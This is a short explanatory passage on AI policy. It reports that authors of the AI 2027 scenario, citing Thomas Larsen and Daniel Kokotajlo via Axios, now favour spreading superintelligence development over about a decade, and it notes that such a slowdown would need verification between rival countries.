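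Several of the people behind *AI 2027* now favour a slower pace instead. In Axios' *First look* (2026) at their plan, Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, describes spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence creates. People could use that time to collect some of the evidence that is now missing, and shorten or lengthen the delay as they learned more. A slowdown would still need much of the same verification as a halt, because each country would want to know that its rivals weren't moving faster than agreed.
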